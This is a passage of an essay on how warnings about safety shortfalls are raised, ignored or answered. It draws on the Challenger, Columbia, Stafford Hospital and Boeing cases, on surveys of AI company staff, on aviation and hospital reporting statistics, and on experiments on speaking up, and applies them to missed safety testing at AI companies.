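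Public cases also overrepresent well-known researchers, who can usually find another job quickly and reach journalists easily. A contractor who rates model answers for an outside vendor has neither advantage, and none of the people named above was a contractor. Public cases also favor subjects that make headlines, such as human extinction. A shortfall of 12 person-days of testing rarely gets coverage, even though a long series of such gaps could let a serious danger through.

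Successful objections are the hardest to find. OpenAI's pause of its largest planned training run in August 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay in November were major decisions, and at least one employee probably argued for them beforehand. If so, they did it in a document or meeting that outsiders have not seen, and the company gets the credit. To learn how often raising a concern works, a researcher would have to start with a company's full log of concerns, including those a manager settled the same day.

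## What accident inquiries found about earlier warnings

No AI company has published such a log. Official accident inquiries are a partial substitute, because investigators can read internal memos and question the people who received them, and can often trace a warning from its author to the last person who saw it.

### Challenger's seal team

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it. Morton Thiokol built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

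The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the written warnings back to the 1970s. Tests had shown that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. In January 1978, John Miller, a branch chief at Marshall, wrote to his superior, Glenn Eudy, that a proper seal was necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. He wrote again a year later, calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to either warning. Eudy had also wanted to correct the design in 1977, but nothing obliged him to answer Miller.

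By the summer of 1985, hot gas had damaged seals on several shuttle flights. On 22 July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor. On 31 July, he asked Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, to dedicate a team to the seal problem, and wrote that they risked losing a flight otherwise. Lund initially acted on the warning, announcing a task force on 20 August.

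But the task force did not get enough people. On 1 October, Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report to the company's project director, Allan McDonald, with the word "HELP!". He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the investigation, that colleagues assigned from manufacturing and quality had other significant work, and that people in other departments were resisting. Three days later, Boisjoly complained that the team lacked management support. By December the team had run one hot gas test, and the early results showed that it needed to redesign the test chamber.

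NASA kept flying during these months, and seals were damaged on both the 30 October and 26 November flights. Ebeling told the other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### The launch constraint

On a flight in April 1985, the main O-ring in one joint never sealed and hot gas reached the backup, the most alarming damage so far. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July with a *launch constraint*. Under NASA's rules, this was supposed to prevent flights until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights.

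Mulloy told the commission that the constraint required managers to look at the latest damage and check that it was still within their experience. In practice, it made them discuss the problem before each flight but did not make them stop flying. Mulloy had imposed the constraint, could waive it, and was responsible for having the boosters ready on time. Senior shuttle managers outside Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report them.

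In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, even though its task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said this was a clerical error and the reason the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. That can't be the whole explanation, because headquarters held its main review on 15 January, before the problem was listed as closed.

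Warnings about the seals also became milder as they moved up. In February 1985, after the coldest launch to that date, an 18-page briefing for managers at Marshall reported that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The version for headquarters nine days later was a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. That August, headquarters did receive a detailed history of the damage, which concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought that this history alone should have led to corrective action before the next flight, so the warning failed at headquarters as well as at Marshall.

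### The call before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening, Lund recommended not flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April under that rule.

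Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove the motor would fail, which he couldn't do. An AI company makes the same mistake if it expects an evaluator who is missing 12 days of tests to prove that the model is dangerous.

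The objection stopped with Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager. His deputy had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from another NASA centre, but Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich late that night about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that the issue had been resolved at his level and that no launch rule required him to pass it on.

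The launch director testified that he would have refused to launch if he had known. He said this after the accident, but the Rogers Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on Challenger by looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she defined misconduct as involving rule violations, so she started with those the commission had listed. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that NASA's own procedures had allowed the waivers that first looked like obvious violations, and that the managers who signed them believed the flights were safe.

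Diane Vaughan called the process *normalization of deviance*. People notice a departure from the design, analyse it and decide that they can tolerate it. They then come to see it as normal and judge the next departure against it.

Measurements of O-ring damage show how this happened. The designers expected hot gas to do no damage to the rings. In November 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. In 1984, managers accepted a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. On the April 1985 flight, gas eroded a ring in a different type of joint by 0.171 inches. Managers blamed that joint's leak-check procedure, changed it and continued flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because people lowered their standards a little after each safe flight.

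Threatening managers with punishment might help if they know that a flight is too dangerous and break the rules to keep to the schedule. It would do little if they sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable. Those managers need a limit set in advance that they cannot change, or a reviewer who took no part in the earlier decisions. Without such a safeguard, an AI company that launches safely after 18 of 30 person-days of testing may plan for 18 next time and accept 15 when that team also runs late.

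Vaughan's explanation doesn't excuse Marshall's failure to report the constraint upwards, which violated a NASA requirement. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the commission found that the joints were hazardous and that the responsible managers at Thiokol and Marshall either knew this or ought to have known it. Her explanation fits managers who should have known about the danger but had normalized it, though not any who fully understood it and flew anyway.

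### Columbia's missing pictures

Seventeen years later, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on film the day after the launch. According to a teaching case from NASA (2013), none of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear image of the impact, and nobody had seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. The analysts asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. Engineers assessing the damage also wanted them, and one, Rodney Rocha, emailed a request to a manager in his own engineering department.

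According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), two managers contacted the military without going through the official channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

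The engineers heard that they could have pictures only if they had a "mandatory need", and most of them could not tell the board what that meant. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. They also did not realise that the refusal was partly an answer to somebody else's request. The manager Rocha had written to emailed him that day, but only to pass on that the shuttle's project office was not requesting outside help, which did not clear up the confusion.

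Rocha wrote another email, in which he said the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

Spaceflight Now reported that Ham later said she had never received a formal request for pictures, and that engineers who disagreed with the damage analysis had been free to say so. Rocha's request had gone to a different manager, but Ham knew that somebody wanted pictures and could have found out why with one call to the team.

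She dropped the matter partly because of the mission's timetable, since turning the shuttle towards the cameras would have interrupted experiments. Notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board show that she also said NASA could do nothing about any damage it found, though nobody had checked this properly. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures would be. Engineers later told the board that a second shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. The board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

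### Nurses' reports at Stafford Hospital

Nurses at Stafford Hospital in England sent a great many warnings about staffing, while engineers in the shuttle cases sent a few about a technical fault. Between 2005 and 2009, some patients at Stafford went without adequate food, water or pain relief. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had cut nursing posts to balance its budget while applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence from the government.

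Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, submitted dozens of incident reports about short staffing and poor care. In 2007, she also complained that senior nurses were pressing staff to falsify waiting times so the department would appear to meet a national four-hour target. She later said that colleagues had threatened her and that she had been afraid to walk to her car after work.

Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the hospital. He heard from staff who had reported shortages and received no feedback, some of whom had given up reporting. His 2013 report concluded that the trust's board had not listened enough to patients and staff, and had put targets, finances and foundation status ahead of acceptable care.

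Donnelly had a reporting form and used it repeatedly, but no particular manager had to reply by a particular date, as one must when an Ohio pharmacist files a staffing objection. The managers who could hire nurses were also trying to save money on them.

### Warnings from Boeing's 737 factory

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that schedule pressure was exhausting the workers and they were making mistakes. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line. He also wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. The two men met in July, but Boeing was trying to build more planes each month and did not stop the line.

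A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. A committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in 2020. It included a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who checked aircraft designs on behalf of the federal regulator. Among those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

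Nobody has shown that tired factory workers caused the crashes, so Pierson's email can't be assumed to have predicted them. In both crashes, flight control software reacted to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed the software that way long before Pierson wrote his email. The faulty sensor in Indonesia was a replacement that a repair company had set up incorrectly. Ethiopian investigators blamed the false readings in the second crash on electrical faults dating from the plane's production, but American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

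The survey is more relevant to the design because it covered people who helped to certify aircraft, but it doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve this software. Pierson's warning deserved a serious answer even if it had nothing to do with the crashes, because exhausted workers can introduce other defects.

### STS-121, an open decision to fly

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Three years earlier, O'Connor had left the decision about Columbia's pictures to the shuttle's managers. This time, he and Scolese wrote their objections by hand on the official certificate of flight readiness (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*).

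Engineers were worried about the ice/frost ramps, the pieces of foam covering brackets on the shuttle's fuel tank. Harwood's *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* reports that many of them wanted NASA to rate the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably destroy a shuttle during the programme's remaining flights. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, put the problem at the top of the risk chart because he thought it was too serious for him to accept alone, whereas Reinartz had chosen in 1986 not to pass engineers' concerns up to his superiors.

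The decision went up to Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, who overruled the two objectors and explained why at a press conference, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another spacecraft came for them, so the danger was to the vehicle and the programme. He was willing to accept that danger for a few flights while engineers designed a better ramp. He also said that the shuttle would retire in 2010 and that NASA had to take some risk to finish the station before then.

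Griffin doubted the "probable" rating because ice/frost ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if every flight had the same 2.6% chance of such a loss, there would still be a 5% chance of 114 flights without one. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss would be about 34% over the 16 flights then planned, but only 8% over three. The record was therefore compatible with the engineers' fear, but it gave some support to flying only a few times before the redesign. Griffin also called it a red flag that NASA's models predicted worse foam losses than its flights had shown.

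O'Connor and Scolese still wanted to redesign the ramps first. But in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they agreed that the crew could return safely and did not oppose Griffin's decision. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. One safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, just as the earlier flights with damaged O-rings had not proved that the seals were safe. But Griffin knew who objected and why, which the managers above Marshall had not known in 1986.

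### Where the warnings stopped

| Warning | Where it stopped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's memos (1978–79) | His superior at Marshall | A duty to reply |
| The seal team's complaints (1985) | Thiokol's management | A date after which flights would stop without a repair |
| Thiokol's advice against a cold launch (1986) | Marshall's shuttle project manager | A decider who was not responsible for the schedule |
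| Requests for pictures of Columbia (2003) | A manager in Rocha's department and the mission management team | An answer that dealt with the engineers' own request |
| Donnelly's incident reports | Hospital management | A named person who had to respond |
| Pierson's email (2018) | The head of the 737 programme | A decider who was not responsible for deliveries |
| Votes against STS-121 (2006) | Nowhere: the administrator answered them | An independent decider |

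Making someone responsible for each warning would have helped Miller and Donnelly most. It would not have been enough at Marshall in 1985, where Mulloy was responsible for both the O-ring problem and the boosters' schedule. Even the STS-121 decision had this weakness, because Griffin answered for the whole agency, including its deadline for finishing the space station. But the two objectors were not responsible for that deadline, and Griffin had to overrule them in public.

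Softened summaries are harder to deal with because they give readers no reason to ask questions. Marshall's director said he was told on the morning of the Challenger launch that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold, but that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed there was no problem. The managers had agreed, but nobody told him that some of Thiokol's engineers still objected. NASA's current procedure for formal dissent is better because the objection itself goes to someone more senior who must answer it. An AI company could do something similar by attaching the evaluator's own note to any summary of the test results.

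### Hindsight and selection bias

Investigators know which warning came before the disaster, but the people who received it had to pick it out from many others, and it was often less clear at the time. Managers should have taken Boisjoly more seriously, but he had not proved that the launch was unsafe. He had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather, and his July memo asked for a team, not an end to flights. On the call before the launch, he could not quantify the danger, and somebody pointed out that a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C).

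Like news stories about AI companies, accident inquiries are subject to selection bias. No commission studies a warning that managers acted on in time or ignored without harm. Challenger and Columbia therefore don't show that managers usually ignore warnings, or that ignored warnings usually end in disaster.

The Challenger managers made a similar error with their own data. The night before the launch, they compared the temperatures of the seven flights with damaged O-rings, left out the 17 flights without damage, and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included all 24 flights and found damage on every one of the four at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

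## Surveys and reporting statistics

Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in news stories and accident inquiries, because they can reach employees who kept quiet as well as those who spoke up. Reporting systems record complaints that never became news. Hospitals, airlines and large companies have produced such data for decades. AI companies have published almost none, so most figures about their staff come from outsiders.

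### What AI company staff tell surveys

AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of the leading developers and run an anonymous survey. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of interviewees did not know about or did not understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One survey respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers were automatically notified when someone took whistleblowing training. If so, the notifications probably discouraged the people who most needed the training from taking it.

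In an August 2025 podcast interview with AIWI's founder, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, host Nathan Labenz said that most insiders did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. He said that about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, more than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and nobody was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it. Labenz is not a neutral source, because he has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, and he says OpenAI dropped him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he complained to the board about the project's size and quality.

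AIWI's campaign page does not give the number of people these findings are based on. AIWI's founder told Labenz that he had spoken to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders", so the number of insiders may have been small. A small sample can be unanimous even when the staff as a whole are not. If 14% of all staff trusted regulators, a random sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

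People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's questions are also more likely to have a concern, so their answers probably exaggerate the distrust. But they have thought about the subject, so their colleagues may know even less about company policy. Awareness may have improved since then, because Anthropic has published its policy and California now requires large developers to tell safety staff about their rights.

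In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The headline is stronger than the survey supports, because Movchan asked about safety, capability and accuracy concerns together. A person who once said nothing about an exaggerated product claim therefore counts among the 82%. "AI workers" could also include people outside the companies that build the most capable models. The answers about equity fit what is known about OpenAI's old exit agreements, but the survey is weak evidence of how often people at leading developers hide a missing safety test.

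AIWI is running a better-documented survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, the channels they use and how their companies evaluate concerns. To check that respondents are genuine, it controls how it recruits them and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It plans to publish a report but not to rank companies.

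All the survey questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the averaged results may hide a serious problem at one company. On the same page, AIWI promises that it collects no metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean two different things by "metadata", but a frightened employee could reasonably decide not to take the survey.

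Recruiting respondents can cause conflict. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Academic researchers may find it easier to get cooperation. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a doctoral project on why workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The project's researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings.

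Counts of public cases cannot replace these surveys. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six about named people and 16 about anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. All six named people tried internal channels first, and each case led to some change at the company. This does not mean that speaking up always works, because complaints that change nothing are less likely to become well known. The collection also includes cases at Facebook and Tesla. Six of the anonymous cases are about OpenAI and five are about xAI, which may reflect where journalists have sources as much as where the problems are.

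### What hospitals fail to record

England's health service surveys its staff every year, and no AI survey comes close to it in size. About 775,000 people answered in 2024, roughly half of those invited. About 62% said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Just over 70% felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice.

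The sample is so large that random error hardly matters, but non-response could change the result substantially. If everyone who ignored the survey felt unsafe, the true share who felt safe would be 31%, and if they all felt safe it would be 81%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the calculation shows why the response rate is more informative than the number of respondents.

The gap between feeling safe to report a problem and being confident that the hospital will respond is useful to know because fear and lack of confidence need different remedies. A hospital can reduce fear by protecting people who report, but it can earn confidence only by fixing the problems they report or explaining why it won't.

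The health service also has *Freedom to Speak Up guardians*, staff who help colleagues raise concerns. Robert Francis recommended them in 2015, after his inquiries into Stafford Hospital. They handled more than 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024, over a quarter more than the year before. Yet the share of staff who felt safe to speak up hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Cases may have risen because more people had heard of the guardians or had something to complain about.

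Measuring how much a reporting system misses requires an independent search for problems. The inspector general of the US health department did this for patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Doctors reviewed the medical records of a random sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and identified events in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems.

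A study published in 2012 found that hospital staff had reported 14% of the events that harmed patients, although every hospital in the study had a reporting system. The main explanation hospital administrators gave was that staff had not regarded the events as reportable, rather than that they were afraid to report them. This accounted for about 60% of all the events. Another quarter were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported on that occasion.

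Reporting did not guarantee a remedy either. Of the 40 events that staff reported, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. Some of the others may not have needed a policy change, since a hospital can respond to a mistake by treating the patient and retraining a nurse.

A follow-up published in 2025 examined patients discharged in October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm. That percentage is much lower than the earlier one, but the two are not directly comparable because the newer study also counted events that hospitals had caught through other monitoring.

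An AI company could avoid much of the confusion about what to report by defining a reportable shortfall in advance. An evaluator can apply a definition like "fewer person-days than the launch rule requires" with little interpretation, but if the definition is "a significant safety concern", she may be unsure whether hers is significant enough.

### Aviation's limited immunity

Pilots in the United States have a strong incentive to report their own mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, less than two years after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington while preparing to land. Six weeks before the crash, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions, but only their own company heard their warning.

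NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots. Suppose a confusing procedure misleads a pilot into climbing above her assigned altitude. She sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call her to clarify the details. They then return the strip as proof that she reported and remove anything in the record that identifies her. The FAA can learn about the procedure without learning who she is.

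If someone reports her own violation within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it, and the FAA discovers it some other way, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, and she must not have had an FAA enforcement finding in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that show a lack of competence are not protected. The FAA can still record that she broke the rule.

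The system receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. This makes it easy for analysts to find recurring problems, such as two airports whose approach routes have similar names. But the total is a poor measure of danger. NASA warns users that reports are voluntary and that the number of reports of any type of event is only a minimum for how often it happens. Pilots may report a harmless altitude error to protect themselves from a fine, and they cannot report a serious error they did not notice.

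Something similar could help at an AI company when the person reporting a shortfall partly caused it. An evaluator who signed off an evaluation as complete and then found that a test had not run would have less reason to hide it if prompt disclosure protected her from discipline. The FAA's exclusion of deliberate violations would also be worth copying, because a manager who knowingly launches without the tests should not escape discipline by filing a report. Neither rule would help much with a shortage that everyone on the team already knows about, because staff then need an answer more than they need immunity.

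### Hotlines and corporate fraud

Companies that use their hotlines heavily seem to get into less legal trouble. In a 2020 study, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from NAVEX, a supplier of hotline systems, to examine nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. As AIWI notes, they found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 article on an earlier version of the work, they wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting (a moderately large difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

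This finding is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned companies to receive more or fewer hotline reports. A well-run company may encourage complaints and also train its managers properly, pay its staff on time and hire good lawyers. Those habits could prevent lawsuits even if nobody read the hotline reports. Stubben and Welch adjusted for measurable differences between companies, but they could not measure every aspect of culture. All the companies had also chosen to buy a hotline from the same supplier, so the results may not apply to companies that don't want one.

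More hotline reports were associated with fewer lawsuits, which suggests that report volume depends heavily on whether employees are willing to report and whether managers respond. If volume mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, more reports should have been associated with more lawsuits. The result is a good reason not to punish a manager whose department produces many reports, but it does not prove that soliciting more reports would make an AI company safer.

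Company surveys warrant more caution. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered over 80% of the damage. Companies cannot count damage they never discovered, so the true share is lower by an unknown amount.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. They credited employees with 17% of detections, journalists and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 7%. In healthcare, where employees can often win a share of the money that the government recovers, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Financial reward is a plausible cause of so large a gap,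 though other differences between the industries may contribute.

Among employees who exposed alleged fraud at large companies and whose names became known, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result. Because the figure comes from fraud cases, it is weak evidence about the risk of asking a manager for two more evaluators.

Employees who disclose problems outside their companies have usually tried internal channels. According to the SEC's 2021 report, cited in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, about three-quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first raised the matter inside their companies. The figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem, because they had no reason to go to the SEC.

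### What ten reports can mean

Suppose that two AI companies each run 400 required safety tests a year and each receive ten reports of shortfalls. Company A has 100 shortfalls, and staff report 10% of them. Company B has ten, and staff report them all. An auditor then picks 40 tests at random from each company and compares the requirements with the logs. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Company A | Company B |
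|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls in a year | 100 | 10 |
| Share reported | 10% | 100% |
| Reports received | 10 | 10 |
| Shortfalls the auditor would expect to find | 10 | 1 |
| Of those, already reported | 1 | 1 |

Companies A and B have the same number of reports, but the audit's 40 tests would probably tell them apart. The tests are too few for a precise estimate, because the auditor has about a one-in-three chance of finding no shortfall at Company B.

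A rising count is also ambiguous. If Company A cuts its shortfalls to 60 and persuades staff to report half of them, its reports triple from 10 to 30 even though it has become safer. An executive whose bonus depended on a low count would have done better by leaving staff afraid to report shortfalls.

The same uncertainty applies to the few formal dissents that NRC staff submit each year and to the staffing forms that a pharmacy keeps on file. It will also apply to California's annual summaries of AI whistleblower reports.

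Independent checks like the auditor's are the best remedy, but auditors miss things too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The researchers compared how often fraud surfaced at those companies and at others. An AI company could learn something similar by giving a new reviewer an old launch file and counting the gaps that the first reviewer did not record.

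The time taken to answer a report is a useful statistic because it shows whether the report could still have affected the decision. The share of reports answered before the relevant launch would be more informative than the average time, as long as automatic acknowledgements don't count as answers.

Companies could also publish the share of reports that led to a change, such as more staff, a later date or a narrower release. A very low share should worry the board, but a very high share is harder to interpret, since employees may be reporting only the cases they are sure will lead to a change.

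AIWI suggests other measures, including the percentage of reports made anonymously over time, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters later left the company. Departures need to be compared with normal staff turnover, because AI researchers change jobs often. A falling share of anonymous reports may mean that trust is growing, or that people have stopped believing the hotline is anonymous. A regular staff survey could help distinguish these explanations.

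Companies can publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. When there are few reports, however, colleagues might guess who made them, for example if there were only three about a particular launch. The company could combine several years or publish ranges, and give the exact figures to its board and an outside auditor.

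## Experiments on speaking up

In an experiment, researchers can watch what people do, or give a safeguard to a random half of them and compare the two groups. Surveys and hotline statistics, by contrast, can't show what would happen if a company changed its rules. The experiments closest to the problem of missed safety work involved students, doctors and garment workers, not AI researchers.

### Prediction and behaviour

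Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, pressured 149 students in Amsterdam to do something unethical. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation in Rome, in which all six participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused two requests to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it at their university and asked the student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic and could not mention any harm. He also hinted at paid work later.

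The students didn't know that the study in Rome was made up. Each student had three minutes alone to think, then moved to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a research ethics committee. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox anonymously.

The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they and the average student would do.

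| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse without reporting | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

These figures slightly understate compliance, because nine of the 14 students who reported had written the message first. In total, 123 of the 149 students, or 83%, did what the experimenter wanted.

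Only five of the 26 students who refused also reported him. The experimenter noticed that most of the others had made up their minds in the first room and then took little interest in their surroundings. The researchers suspect that these students never considered doing more than refusing. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake. If she only declines to sign "evaluation complete", she avoids making a false statement, but the executive who approves the launch may still not know that tests are missing.

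The three groups did not differ significantly on any of six personality traits, but with only 14 reporters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) reports a later series of experiments with 600 students, in which people low in right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, a readiness to submit to established authority) were more likely to disobey.

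The students could leave at any time without penalty, and the request was plainly wrong. An understaffed evaluation is more ambiguous, and the evaluator has to keep working with the same manager. Those differences might make silence more common at an AI company, though professional pride could make it less common. The 9.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many AI staff would report a skipped test. But the gap between prediction and behaviour is so wide that a company would learn little by asking employees whether they *would* report one, and should instead ask what they did the last time a test was skipped.

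### Training doctors to challenge colleagues

When employees don't speak up, companies often give them a training course. A course can make people feel more willing to speak up without changing what they do, so a questionnaire at the end is a poor test of whether it worked.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) measured behaviour instead. The researchers ran a 50-minute workshop on speaking up for 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, as part of a compulsory course in crisis management. All 71 went through a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. The researchers randomly assigned 35 to take the workshop before the simulation and 36 after it, then compared videos of the two groups.

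The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three situations, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. If half of the untrained doctors spoke up, a study of this size would reliably detect an improvement only if about 80% of the trained doctors did so. It could have missed a smaller improvement that was still worth the 50 minutes the workshop took.

Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart had more success teaching junior doctors, who got better at challenging other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. Trainees may have had more to learn about how to object, or fewer settled habits. But improvement in a simulation doesn't show that they would challenge a real surgeon a year later.

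The Boston doctors' explanations may be more useful than the comparison. They often said they stayed silent because they were unsure about the problem, respected the other person's experience or feared repercussions. They said that getting a second opinion and having a set form of words helped them speak up. Knowing the other person was given as a reason both for speaking up and for staying silent, presumably because a friend is easier to approach but more awkward to correct.

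A company can deal with some of these obstacles without a course. A clear definition of a shortfall reduces the uncertainty, and a form provides the wording, but neither does much about repercussions.

### How a threat prevents a report

Anonymity, the usual remedy for fear of repercussions, does not always help. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) cites two studies by Kaplan and colleagues. In one, people were no more likely to say they would report wrongdoing through an anonymous channel than through one that recorded their names. In the other, an external hotline with stronger safeguards did no better than an internal one. Both studies measured stated intentions, which the Amsterdam experiment gives reason to distrust.

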